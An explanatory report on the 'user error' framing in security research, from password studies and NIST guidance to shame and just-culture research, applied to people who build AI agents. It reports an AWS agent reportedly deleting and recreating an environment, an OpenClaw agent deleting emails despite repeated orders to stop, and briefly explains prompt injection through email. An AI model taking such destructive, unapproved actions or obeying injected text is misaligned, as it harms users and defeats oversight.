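# Blaming users for security failures: what the evidence shows and what it predicts for people who build AI agents

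## What "user error" means in security and what is in dispute

A user error is a mistake a person makes while using a computer system. When an attacker gets in or data disappears, security specialists often attribute the failure to user error, such as picking a weak password, opening the wrong attachment or leaving a setting open. Since the late 1990s, researchers in usable security, the field that studies how people use, misuse and avoid security mechanisms, have argued that many of these mistakes result from how the tools and rules work. The argument now extends to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as files, email or a command line.

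A recent failure at Amazon has been described in two ways. In December 2025, part of the company's cloud business, AWS, failed after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make a change. *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Engadget's summary of Financial Times reporting, cites people familiar with the matter who describe a failure of the tool. They say Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that, according to employees, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

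Amazon responded on February 20, 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said the disruption affected one service, a cost-tracking tool, in one of 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

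The two accounts are mostly compatible. An engineer held wide permissions, the agent inherited them, and nobody else had to approve the change. No attacker took part, but the incident is still a security matter because access control is a security mechanism. The dispute is over which of these conditions to call the cause. Amazon attributed the failure to a person, but it did not say who had set up the role, and permissions "broader than expected" may have surprised the engineer as well. Amazon then changed the system by requiring peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

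### The user-error framing

People who call a security failure "user error" attribute it to the carelessness or ignorance of the person who used the tool. The best-known form of this explanation is a slogan, which the security writer Bruce Schneier worded in 2000 as "people are the weakest link in the chain". The hacker Kevin Mitnick, who told a US Senate committee that he had obtained more passwords by trickery than by cracking, argued that companies wasted money on firewalls while neglecting that link. Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001) agreed in *Transforming the "Weakest Link"* that more technology alone would not help, but they objected to the label because they thought it implied that users were to blame. Although "people" could include engineers, Mc Mahon (2020) argued that those who repeat the slogan mean end users, not the makers of the other links.

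System administrators have jokes for the same idea. According to the *luser* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, someone at MIT patched a shared computer around 1975 to greet people with a count of "losers" instead of "users". Hackers secretly changed the message back and forth until one of them tried "lusers", which stuck. One machine later accepted "luser" as the command for requesting help. Help desks use PEBKAC, short for "problem exists between keyboard and chair". The Jargon File's *PEBKAC* entry marks the term "very derogatory" and "not used with the public". The second note matters for any argument about harm, because a customer who never hears the joke cannot feel shamed by it, though it may still affect how the help desk treats the next call.

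Surveys of professionals provide more current but less precise evidence. In Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report* (2026), which covers 725 IT and security professionals, 74% ranked negligent insiders as a top concern and 59% malicious ones. Proofpoint (2026) polled 1,600 chief information security officers, and 79% called human risk their organisation's biggest vulnerability. That figure was 74% in 2024 (Security Magazine, 2024) and 66% in 2025, so there is no steady trend.

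"Human risk" also includes deliberate harm by insiders. Among the organisations in Proofpoint's survey that had lost data, 46% named malicious or criminal insiders as a cause and 38% named careless ones. TechRadar's *Insider threats could be the biggest risk your business faces this year* describes a Mimecast poll of 2,500 IT and security decision makers, in which respondents worried equally about malice and negligence. Proofpoint and Mimecast both sell products against insider risk. A security chief who ranks people as the largest vulnerability also doesn't necessarily blame them, and might instead think the company's own tools are badly designed.

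Researchers make the stronger claim that practitioners hold users responsible. Sasse and Rashid (2019) write in *Human Factors*, a chapter of a reference work for the profession, that most practitioners think users break rules because they don't understand the risks or are too lazy, but the chapter gives no figure for "most". Zimmermann and Renaud (2019) examined how government, industry and hackers think about cybersecurity in *Moving from a human as problem to a human as solution*, and concluded that all three generally treat individuals as "a problem". Julie Haney, a computer scientist at the US standards agency NIST, wrote in 2023 that specialists burden and belittle the people they expect to behave securely, but stressed that some teams do better.

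Experts' attitudes toward users may have improved since 2000, however. Jason Nurse, who studies the psychology of security at the University of Kent, said in Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews* in 2025 that experts were calling users stupid five or ten years earlier, and that he now rarely hears it without someone objecting. Nurse is well placed to notice, but one person's account is weak evidence that the whole profession has changed. It is still a reason not to assume that attitudes are the same as they were in 2000.

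### Early dissent

The opposing view came from the same university in the same year as the "luser" joke. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The last, psychological acceptability, is that designers should make the interface easy enough "that users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". The mechanism should also match users' existing idea of what they want to protect. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users will make errors if they must translate that idea into a very different language.

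The same list includes fail-safe defaults, which deny access until someone grants it. A mistake in such a design tends to lock out a person who should have access, and that person complains. If access is open by default, a mistake lets in someone who should stay out, and nobody may notice. This principle led to what security engineers now call a secure default, a setting that is safe as shipped, so a person must act to make it unsafe.

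Two more of the principles apply to the Amazon outage. Least privilege, under which every program and user gets only the access the job needs, would have limited what Kiro could delete. The peer review that Amazon introduced afterwards is a form of separation of privilege, which requires two keys held separately. Saltzer and Schroeder drew their principles from experience with existing systems, without measuring how users behave, and offered them as warnings rather than absolute rules.

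Measurement came much later, with the founding studies of usable security in 1999. That year, Whitten and Tygar found that motivated people could not use email encryption correctly, and Adams and Sasse traced insecure password habits to the password rules themselves. In 2001, Sasse and colleagues could still write that security research had largely ignored the human factor. By 2019 the dissent had become a textbook position, and Sasse and Rashid stated flatly that the fault does not lie primarily with users. Four years later, Haney complained that the people who run security do not know this research exists.

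### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of the user-error framing tend to make three claims together. The design claim is that many failures specialists call user error come from the design of the tool or the rule. The blame claim is that blaming or mocking people makes safe practice spread more slowly. The remedy claim is that changing defaults and tools improves security more than telling people to be careful.

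Any of these could be true while the others are false. If a study proved that a password rule demands more memory than people have, nothing would follow about mockery. Sasse and colleagues traced password failures to design but still recommended a form of blame. In the same paper, they advised employers to punish bad password behaviour, whether or not it had led to a break-in, and to let other staff see the punishment.

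If a safer default works, that does not prove the design claim either. The default protects careless users as well as confused and overworked ones, so the remedy claim could hold even if users were as careless as the slogan implies. Conversely, a tool may be the cause of a failure, and redesigning it may still help less than expected. Nurse warns that people who find a very secure product too difficult will look for a way around it.

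The claim that blaming users makes security worse requires the most evidence. Supporting it means showing that people who were blamed later behaved less safely, or that toolmakers who blamed users improved their tools more slowly, than they would have otherwise. The surveys show only that blaming users is a common attitude, which makes its effects worth testing.

If blame does slow safe practice, it could be because someone who expects ridicule or punishment may hide an error, or may not ask the question that would have prevented it. Security staff then hear of problems late, and colleagues don't learn from them. Computer Weekly reports that many organisations still treat mistakes as something to punish or mock, but the effect on safe practice is less certain. Some of the people whom Sasse and colleagues interviewed followed password rules they thought unnecessary because they wanted to protect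 their professional reputation, so fear of looking bad can also make people more careful.

Blaming users could also affect what designers do. Once people attribute a failure to a careless user, they have no reason to reconsider the design, and the natural response is more training. For *Hacking Humans*, Klimburg-Witjes and Wentland (2021) attended three cybersecurity conferences as ethnographers and analysed the field's documents. They found that experts shifted responsibility from institutions to individual users through stories about "the oblivious employee" and "fixing human flaws". This is good evidence about how experts talk, but it doesn't show whether toolmakers then changed less. Amazon blamed user error and added a safeguard anyway, so blame doesn't always prevent a design change. But Amazon built the tool, employed the user and ran the service that failed. A vendor whose customers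 bear the loss has less reason to act.

### AI agents and the people who build them

An agent builder is a person who assembles, configures or deploys an AI agent. This report focuses mainly on hobbyists and small startups. Many of them vibe code, which means they make software by describing it to an AI system, with little or no human review of the code. They may connect an agent to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each added server lets the agent do more, so a mistake can cause more damage.

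OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines or servers, sometimes where anyone on the internet can reach it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. It began deleting emails anyway. In messages that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she wrote "Do not do that" and, two minutes later, "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. Yue said her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses earlier conversation to fit the model's limits, and that her instruction was lost as a result.

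In this case the user, Yue, blamed herself. She called it a "rookie mistake", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and said she had grown overconfident after weeks of success on a small test inbox. Tom's Hardware reported that other people told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". That could be described as her not knowing the right command, but it is equally reasonable to ask why an emergency stop should depend on exact wording.

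Some of the same commenters raised prompt injection, in which an agent reads a web page, email or file as data but follows text in it as an instruction. An attacker could email Yue such text, and her agent might then give the attacker access to the accounts she had linked. This is harder to call user error because the owner doesn't have to click on anything. The attack only requires that the owner let the agent read mail, which is what the owner installed it to do.

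People who build AI agents are already being blamed in the language once used for users. James Andersen, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that some clients complain of "lazy engineering" by developers who give AI tools too much latitude. He attributed this to pressure on those developers to deliver faster. The word "user" also fits agent builders awkwardly. According to the Jargon File's *user* entry, the term is relative, and even a skilled hacker is a user of any program he does not work on himself. A startup founder who deploys an agent is a user of the model and the framework, but a designer to the customers. The design claim can therefore excuse the founder as a user while still holding the founder responsible as a designer.

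### What each kind of evidence can show

Sasse and colleagues used several methods to study the rising number of password resets at the British telecoms company BT, and their results show what each method can reveal. In six months of helpdesk logs, 91.7% of resets came from users who needed fewer than six a month. Security staff had believed that the rise was caused by a few careless "repeat offenders" who needed six or more. Sasse and colleagues restate the figure as more than 90% of users failing to cope, which does not follow, because it is a share of resets and not of people. Logs of this kind count events reliably but record few of the reasons for them.

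To find out why password problems happened, the team collected questionnaires from 144 employees, who had an average of 16 passwords each and described their most recent problem. Such answers depend on memory and candour. The team also interviewed 17 people and learned things nobody had thought to ask about, such as that colleagues regard a person with good password habits as "paranoid". Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common that view is. The team did not use any of these methods to compare people under different rules, so the BT work supports the design claim but does not test a remedy.

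Researchers can make that comparison with experiments. In a laboratory, they can randomly assign people to different tools and attribute the difference in errors to the tool, but the task is artificial and participants have nothing of their own at stake. Field trials do the same with people at their real work, but can often measure only a narrow outcome, such as clicks on a simulated phishing email. A useful experiment on the claim about blame would vary the blame people receive and then track what they report, hide or ask.

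Measurements of deployed systems show behaviour at a larger scale than any trial can. A scan of the internet can count the copies of a program that respond without a password, but it cannot show whether their owners were careless, misinformed or content with the risk. Counts from before and after a vendor changes a default come closer to testing the remedy claim, if nothing else important changed at the same time. Case histories give the order of events and sometimes the motives, but usually rely on people with a stake in who is blamed. In the Amazon case, employees and the company agree on the permissions but name different causes.

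## Why people ignore security rules: interviews and cost estimates

In 1999, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, then at University College London, published *Users Are Not the Enemy*, the first influential account of why employees break password rules. Sasse later wrote in her lecture slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, that the work began with the rising cost of password resets at BT.

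Adams and Sasse started with a web questionnaire on how people created passwords, how often they used them and how well they remembered them. They received 139 replies, about half from one technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then held 30 in-depth interviews at that company and a construction firm, keeping the script loose so that employees could raise problems the researchers had not thought of.

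The researchers analysed the interviews using grounded theory, a social science method that involves labelling each passage of a transcript by topic, grouping the labels into categories and working out how the categories relate, rather than testing a hypothesis. Like the BT interviews, this method can reveal causes but not how common they are.

The analysis produced four factors behind password behaviour:

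- **The number of passwords.** Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote passwords down in some form, and one employee blamed monthly forced changes for it. Half also linked their passwords through a common element (name1, name2, name3), then mixed up the variants.
- **Password content.** The features that make a password hard to guess also make it hard to remember, and users had little idea which passwords were strong.
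- **Fit with work.** People who worked on shared files as a group saw no sense in individual passwords, so they shared them.
- **Beliefs about security and sensitivity.** Employees treated personnel files as sensitive but often thought customer databases and financial data mattered less.

*Making Passwords Secure and Usable* (Adams, Sasse and Lunt, 1997) had already reported much of this pattern. It linked users' problems to how many passwords they had and how often they used them.

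Adams and Sasse also explained how security departments helped cause the habits they complained about. The departments saw users as a risk and told them only what they needed to know. Users therefore had to guess at the threats, often guessed wrong, and saw little point in the rules. When they wrote passwords down or shared them, the departments took this as proof of carelessness and tightened the rules, which gave people more to remember. This account is plausible and fits what employees said, but Adams and Sasse did not follow a department over time to check whether its rules tightened and habits got worse.

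Adams and Sasse found that many users did misunderstand the threats, which partly supports attributing security failures to user error. But they thought security departments had kept users ignorant and had set rules that even a well-informed person would struggle to follow.

### A second look, with diaries

*The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies* (Inglesant and Sasse, 2010) examined whether anything had changed. The researchers asked 32 staff at a university and a financial company to record every password they used during a working week, and then interviewed them. The diaries contained 982 usable events and 144 distinct passwords.

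Both employers made staff change their passwords regularly, but the university's rules were harder to follow. A new password had to have seven or eight characters, could not contain a dictionary word and could not resemble any of the previous 12. The financial company only required that it not be identical to any of the previous nine, so staff could change one character. Nine of the 15 university participants admitted writing down their main password, compared with none of the 17 at the financial company.

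This is the closest the interview research comes to comparing rules, and it favours the design claim. The comparison is rough, though, because 12 of the 17 participants at the financial company worked in its security team. The lenient rule also had a drawback, as at least three of the other five participants described plainly weak passwords, such as an object on the desk followed by a number.

The university's rules also disrupted work. After a reset, the new password could take two hours to reach every system. One participant was warned that a password was about to expire but kept putting off the change, for fear of forgetting the new one and losing two hours. Participants almost never changed passwords voluntarily. Outside the 40 passwords with enforced changes, only 10 were changed more than once a year, and five of those only because participants had forgotten them.

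### The compliance budget

Employees have to follow other security rules besides those for passwords. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policy. They proposed a model in which employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and for the company. The drawbacks include the effort of the task, delays to their real work and having to start again when something fails. The benefits include a lower risk of sanctions and of a breach that could harm the company.

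The "budget" is how much of this burden a person will tolerate. Sasse stresses that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that it accumulates over tasks. Her examples include people who spend 30 minutes a day logging in, and people who use a dipping-bird toy or a device that jiggles the mouse to keep their screens from locking. The model implies that a sensible new rule can make a company less secure, because employees may drop a more important rule in order to follow it.

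Beautement and colleagues did not measure anyone's budget, which is the model's weakness. Saying that an employee stopped complying because the budget ran out explains nothing unless someone measured the load beforehand. Sasse's slides mention laboratory studies of perceived effort that were meant to fill this gap.

In *Information Security and People*, Pham, Pham and colleagues concluded from a series of case studies that making compliance easier does not necessarily improve security practice.

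### Shadow security

The largest of these interview studies, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), analysed 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each with staff of a multinational company in Britain and the United States. Many participants broke the rules even though all 118 showed that they understood why the information they handled mattered, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it.

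Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the safeguards employees devise when they think they can't follow the official policy. One employee had no encrypted memory stick, so he copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. Thirty-seven participants wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used, and took some care to protect the list. Thirteen described staff using colleagues' accounts because getting their own access took so long. One new team member got access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.

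Other workarounds had less to do with security. Fifty-three participants said that security mechanisms had blocked their work, and 43 had worked outside the rules. A colleague had taught one of them to ask senders to change a file's extension so it would get past the company's filter.

Managers often supplied the rules that staff actually followed. Fifty-seven participants said they learned about security mainly by talking to their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. As a result, practice differed between teams. Kirlappos and colleagues do not claim that these home-made safeguards are good enough. As an example of false security, they cite the man with the memory stick, who believed that deleting the files had dealt with the risk.

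These findings count against the view that people break rules because they don't care. But the participants were volunteers who had responded to an item in the company newsletter, and employees with no interest in security were probably less likely to reply. Participants also had a motive to make their shortcuts sound reasonable, even though they were promised anonymity. The counts include only people who mentioned something, so more than 37 may have written down passwords.

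Sasse also co-authored the 1999, 2008, 2010 and 2014 studies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from separate groups would be, although the organisations and methods differed.

The interviews contain very little about blame. Eight participants in the shadow-security study said nobody acted on the security concerns they had raised, and 13 others saw no attempt to improve matters. People who get no answer may well stop reporting, but the cause would be indifference rather than ridicule. Ashenden and Sasse, in *CISOs and Organisational Culture*, interviewed five chief information security officers and found that they struggled to gain credibility and engage with employees. That fits the distance staff described but does not show whether blame caused it. None of these studies compared people who had been blamed with people who had not.

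### Herley's arithmetic

Interviews can show that people find security advice burdensome, but not whether the burden is worth it. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to assess that in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that users who reject most security advice are choosing rationally, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do.

His test for a piece of advice is whether

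cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average user then loses six minutes a year. To save users time overall, even advice that prevents every attack must take less than six minutes a year to follow, which is just under one second a day. Every user has to spend that time, although only the few who would have become victims benefit.

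Herley applied the test to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. The standard advice was to read the web address carefully before logging in. He valued people's time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage, and assumed that 180 million American adults were online.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average clean-up time per user | 0.37% of users × 10 hours | 2.22 minutes a year |
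| Time spent reading addresses | 1 minute × 365 days | 365 minutes a year |
| Time cost compared with time saved | 365 ÷ 2.22 | 164 times as much |
| One hour of every user's time | 180 million × $14.50 | $2.6 billion |
| Clean-up time for all users | $2.6 billion × 2.22 ÷ 60 | $96 million a year |
| Advice for all users | $2.6 billion × 365 ÷ 60 | $15.9 billion a year |

Phishing also causes direct losses to victims and banks, which Herley estimated at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user. Adding the value of the clean-up time brings the total to $156 million, so following the advice still costs about 100 times as much as the harm.

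Herley assumed a minute a day, but the advice would fail the test even if it took only one second a day and stopped all phishing. The full $156 million is equivalent to about 3.6 minutes of each user's time per year, and a second a day spent on web addresses adds up to about six minutes.

A more serious problem is that Herley, in estimating the benefit, treats the harm that phishing still does as the most that the advice could prevent. This is correct for new advice, but if some people already follow the advice, his estimate leaves out the losses they have avoided and so understates what the advice is worth. Herley could answer that hardly anyone follows it, since he argues that users ignore most of what they are told, but he has no figure for how many more victims there would be if everyone stopped being careful.

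The same problem affects his most striking claim, about the warnings that browsers show when a website's security certificate is faulty. Herley could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user, and he concluded that practically all of them were false alarms. But he observed that phishing sites do without certificates because attackers don't want to set off the warning. The warnings may therefore limit what attackers can do, even if no user can say that a warning saved them. Herley accepted that certificates were still necessary.

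Herley estimated that a typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so using a separate password for each account would mean remembering 3.9 times as many. He had no data on how many break-ins this would prevent. To set an upper limit, he used PayPal's total fraud losses to calculate that following all security advice should take a PayPal user no more than about a minute a year. That figure is unreliable because he applied PayPal's fraud rate to its revenue, while payment companies normally state fraud as a share of the money they handle, which is far larger.

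Herley also says that users understand the risks better than experts do, which his cost estimates can't prove. People might ignore advice because they sense that following it takes more effort than it's worth, or they might be lazy and make the right choice by chance. The interviews give his claim some support, since employees described weighing effort against risk, but they may have come up with that reasoning only after taking the shortcut.

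Adams and Sasse wanted security departments to tell users more about the threats. Herley instead thought that the security community needed educating, and he wanted it to collect data on actual harm, withdraw outdated advice and rank the rest by importance.

### When the harm falls on someone else

"Externalities" in Herley's title are costs that fall on people other than the one who causes them. He counts the effort that criminals and security advice impose on ordinary users, but not the harm that a hijacked account or computer does to third parties, even though his paper shows that such harm can be large. In one spam campaign, 350 million messages produced $2,731 in sales. If 1% of them reached an inbox and each took two seconds of attention, the recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000. Spammers commonly send such mail from other people's infected computers, whose owners bear almost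 none of this cost.

Counting the harm to other people changes the result of the test. Take the earlier attack, which hits 1% of users and takes 10 hours of each victim's time, and suppose that a precaution prevents it but takes each user 20 minutes a year. A user would spend 20 minutes to save an average of six, and would be right to refuse. Now suppose (the number is invented) that each hijacked computer also takes a total of 100 hours from other people. The precaution then saves those people an average of 60 minutes per user per year. That makes it well worth 20 minutes to society, even though the user who takes it still loses time on average.

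Refunds also leave bank customers with little financial reason to be careful. Herley notes that US rules limit a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers to $50 if the customer reports the loss within two days, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. Banks therefore have a strong reason to build systems that tolerate careless customers. When an infected computer attacks strangers, however, its owner and the maker of its software may both avoid paying for the damage.

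Inglesant and Sasse raised a version of this objection for workplaces. Herley was writing mostly about consumers, whose own losses are small. Inglesant and Sasse argued that a weak password is not a rational choice for a university employee, because it can expose student records and the damage could be incalculable. In their view, staff understood this and chose weak passwords anyway because strong ones took too much effort. Someone who deploys an AI agent that reads customers' mail is in much the same position as the employee, since the customers would suffer much of the harm from a security failure.

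The objection therefore means that "it was rational for me" is not a complete defence. It still doesn't justify treating the failure as user error, because telling people to be careful works worst where they gain least from being careful. The system's designer has to make the precaution easier or remove the need for the user to decide.

### NIST changes its mind

NIST writes its password guideline for federal agencies, but many other organisations copy it. When Inglesant and Sasse did their fieldwork, NIST still recommended regular password changes, and both employers they studied enforced them. In 2017 NIST reversed this advice, saying that organisations "should not" require periodic changes or impose composition rules such as a compulsory mix of letters, digits and symbols.

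The agency's published answers to common questions, *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, give the reasons for dropping periodic password changes. People who must change a password tend to alter the old one in a predictable way, so an attacker who has the old one can try the same alterations. People also have less reason to choose a strong password if they know it will soon expire. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) refer to analyses of stolen password databases, which showed that composition rules helped less than expected and made passwords much harder to use and remember.

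NIST thus relied heavily on evidence about what attackers can guess. Interviews had documented the burden on users for years, but security departments could always reply that the burden was worth it. That reply became much less convincing once the databases showed how little protection the rules provided. In *Improving password system effectiveness*, a doctoral thesis based partly on surveys and system logs at BT, Brostoff (2005) had already concluded that expiry increases password problems because people are most likely to have trouble just after a change.

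The fourth revision, which NIST published in July 2025 after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments, turned the advice into a prohibition. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the relevant chapter, now uses "shall not" instead of "should not" for both periodic password changes and composition rules. NIST uses "should not" to discourage a practice and "shall not" to forbid it for anyone who claims to follow the guideline. An organisation must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

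Much of the work has moved from the user to the operator. The operator must check new passwords against a list of common and stolen ones, limit the number of failed guesses and let people use password managers. But users must now choose passwords of at least 15 characters, or at least eight if the account also requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

Eighteen years passed between *Users Are Not the Enemy* and NIST's first reversal, and another eight before the outright ban. The slow pace of standards work and the lack of good data on stolen passwords in 1999 could help explain the delay, so it doesn't prove that blaming users held back better rules. Even clear official advice spreads slowly. In September 2024, seven years after the reversal, *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* (Hickford, 2024), a public comment on the draft, asked NIST for plainer wording because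 many security professionals Hickford had worked with still believed that NIST recommended expiry.

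## What blame, shame and punishment do: surveys and experiments

NIST changed its advice on what organisations should ask of users. The claim about blame depends instead on how an employer should treat someone who still makes a mistake. Supporters of blame expect an embarrassed employee to take more care next time, while critics expect the employee to hide the next mistake.

### Shame after a security incident

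*Shame in Cyber Security* (Renaud, Searle and Dupuis) surveyed people who had accidentally caused a security incident at work about how they felt and how their employer responded. Respondents often felt guilt and shame, which the employer's response either eased or made worse.

Renaud (2021) describes the survey in a Wall Street Journal article, *Why companies shouldn't shame employees who fall for hacking scams*. She distinguishes guilt from shame. People who feel guilty think about the mistake and can try to put it right, while people who feel ashamed see themselves as the problem and tend to withdraw or get angry.

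The respondents fell into two groups. In one, managers had yelled at employees, embarrassed them in front of colleagues or stopped trusting them. One woman's employer sent the phishing email she had fallen for to the whole company as a warning, with her name still in the "To" field. Another respondent temporarily lost computer access. In the other group, employers had been understanding and had explained how to repair the damage. These employees were keen to make up for their mistakes, and some who had expected to be fired were very grateful. Renaud says their relationships with their employers grew much stronger, while relationships in the first group suffered, perhaps permanently.

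This is fairly good evidence that public shaming hurts people and sours their view of their employer, but the evidence about its effect on security is weaker. The researchers did not ask what the shamed employees did wrong afterwards, because people rarely admit to such things even anonymously. Renaud instead relies on a general claim that ashamed people feel less loyal and behave less ethically, and suggests that disloyal employees have little reason to behave securely. That is a reasonable guess, but she gives no figures on whether the two groups differed in reporting their next mistake. The harsh employers may also have faced different incidents. A manager is more likely to shout after an expensive break-in or at an employee he already distrusts, and either the break-in or the distrust could damage the relationship even if the shouting had no effect.

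*MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of research on human factors in security, reports mixed effects from shame. Employees sometimes have a better attitude to a security policy because they want to avoid the shame of breaking it. But using shame to motivate people does not generally improve their attitudes, and it can leave them paralysed or preoccupied with protecting themselves. Shame can also lower people's confidence that they can carry out security tasks.

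The same review reports that people can be too ashamed to ask for help, especially when they know very little about the technology. The workplace survey applies only loosely to hobbyists who build AI agents, because they have no manager to shout at them and no security department to report to. But they do have to decide whether to ask basic questions in front of strangers, and beginners who expect mockery have a reason not to.

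### How onlookers judge a mistake

In 2024, the same three researchers, Dupuis, Searle and Renaud, asked 60 people to judge two invented workplace incidents for *Finding Grace in Responses to Adverse Cybersecurity Incidents*. In one, Sam fails to do his share of a marketing project, the launch fails and his co-worker Pat suffers for it. In the other, Alex falls for a phishing email and a co-worker, Jordan, has to do extra work. Participants wrote what they thought would happen next and how everyone involved might respond. They also filled in questionnaires, some of them from the co-worker's point of view.

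Most of the written answers about Sam called for punishment, usually dismissal. Participants were far gentler with Alex. They pointed out how convincing such emails can be, and expected the company to retrain everybody instead of singling out one person ("Everyone takes cybersecurity training again and they all hate it"). A minority still thought Alex would be reprimanded, be dismissed or miss a pay rise, and one thought Alex might feel like an outcast.

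| Average score (higher means more) | Sam, failed launch | Alex, phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Co-worker would avoid him or her | 3.13 | 1.89 |
| Co-worker would want revenge | 1.91 | 1.38 |
| Co-worker would decide to forgive | 3.26 | 4.01 |
| Participant would rely on him or her | 2.38 | 4.26 |
| Participant would share sensitive information | 3.26 | 4.32 |

All five differences are too large to attribute to chance, but they don't show that people forgive security mistakes in general. Alex, unlike Sam, was deceived by an outside criminal. Sam also failed at his own job, whereas security was a side task for Alex, which Dupuis and colleagues offer as one explanation. Someone who leaves a customer database open, or gives an agent more permissions than it needs, may resemble Sam more than Alex.

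Dupuis and colleagues contrast these results with the 2021 survey, in which they say condemnation was widespread, and suggest that people have become more forgiving because AI has made attacks harder to spot. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the earlier survey drew on real incidents and how employers responded to them, while the later one asked bystanders about fictional characters. A manager who has to explain a real loss to customers may be less forgiving than someone answering a questionnaire about Alex.

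Colleagues who see someone treated harshly may also learn from it. *Shaken to the Core* (Searle, Renaud and van der Werff, 2024) describes two paths that trust can take after an incident, depending on how the organisation responds. The paper builds this theory from earlier research and does not test it on new data. If the theory is right, a study that follows only the person who made the mistake will miss part of the effect.

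### Two ways to explain an error

Researchers in aviation and medicine have argued about blame for longer than security researchers have, and much of their vocabulary comes from the psychologist James Reason. He distinguished two ways of explaining mistakes, the person approach and the system approach. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises the person approach as attributing an error to the inattention, forgetfulness or carelessness of whoever made it, which is also how the user-error framing explains security failures. People who take the system approach expect mistakes even in the best organisations, and look for the conditions that made an error likely or let it do harm.

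Reason's "Swiss cheese" model illustrates the system approach. An organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *It is time to talk about people*, a paper on healthcare, explains the model's two kinds of weakness. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and latent errors are weaknesses that were already there. In the Amazon outage, the change to the live system was the active failure, and the wide permissions and the missing second approval were latent errors.

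The person approach is attractive because blaming an individual is easier and more satisfying than taking on an institution, but it makes a recurring trap harder to find. Mc Mahon's *In Defence of the Human Factor* argues that "someone clicked on a link" is an acceptable explanation for a breach because everyone knows what to do next, which is to fire that person, whereas repairing badly maintained networks would be difficult and expensive. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

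### Where a just culture draws the line

Reason thought that people are sometimes to blame. In his foreword to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from a network of airlines, regulators and unions, he criticised the "no-blame" culture that became popular in the 1990s. He wrote that it offered no way to deal with people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things, or to tell them apart from people who had made honest mistakes. He preferred a just culture, in which people trust that they can report errors safely but also know which behaviour is unacceptable. Aviation organisations that tried this generally judged that only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events were culpable.

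GAIN lists four kinds of behaviour, in order of seriousness:

- **Human error.** The person did something they did not mean to do.
- **Negligence.** The person failed to notice a risk that a reasonable person in that job would have noticed.
- **Recklessness.** The person saw an obvious and unjustified risk and took it anyway.
- **Wilful violation.** The person knew what would result and went ahead.

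*Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, a paper on healthcare, distinguishes human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. It recommends redesigning the system after a human error, coaching people who drift into risky habits, and disciplining only those who are reckless. The recommended response depends on the behaviour, not on how much damage it caused.

Investigators can decide a particular case with Reason's substitution test, by asking people with the same job and comparable experience whether they would have acted differently, given how things looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", blaming the individual achieves nothing. Many of the employees whom Adams and Sasse studied would pass, because so many of the others also wrote passwords down. Another test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as likely to cause a serious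 error, such as working a double shift until exhausted.

Both tests assume a profession with shared standards, which agent builders don't really have. It isn't clear who the comparable person is when a shop owner builds a customer-service agent over a weekend. GAIN is surprisingly strict about unqualified workers, since an employee can be reckless simply by failing to recognise that he is unqualified. But it adds that the organisation may instead have failed by not training him. With vibe coding there may be no such organisation, and the companies that sell the tools advertise that no training is necessary.

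### What happens to reports when punishment goes away

The main practical argument for a just culture is that people report more. More reports could of course mean that people are making more mistakes, because

number of reports = number of errors × share of errors that people report.

Suppose that nurses on a hospital ward make 100 errors a year and report 10% of them, so the ward records 10. If the errors fall to 80 and the nurses start reporting half, the ward records 40. It has become safer, but its official count has quadrupled. (The numbers are invented.)

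Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, recorded 550 runway incursions in 2004 and 611 in 2005 (Learmount, 2006). A runway incursion is when something is on a runway that should not be there. Eurocontrol believed the number rose because people were reporting more incursions, and said that high-risk ones were becoming less common. The decline in high-risk incursions supports this explanation, because near-collisions are harder to hide than minor slips, so their count depends less on people's willingness to report.

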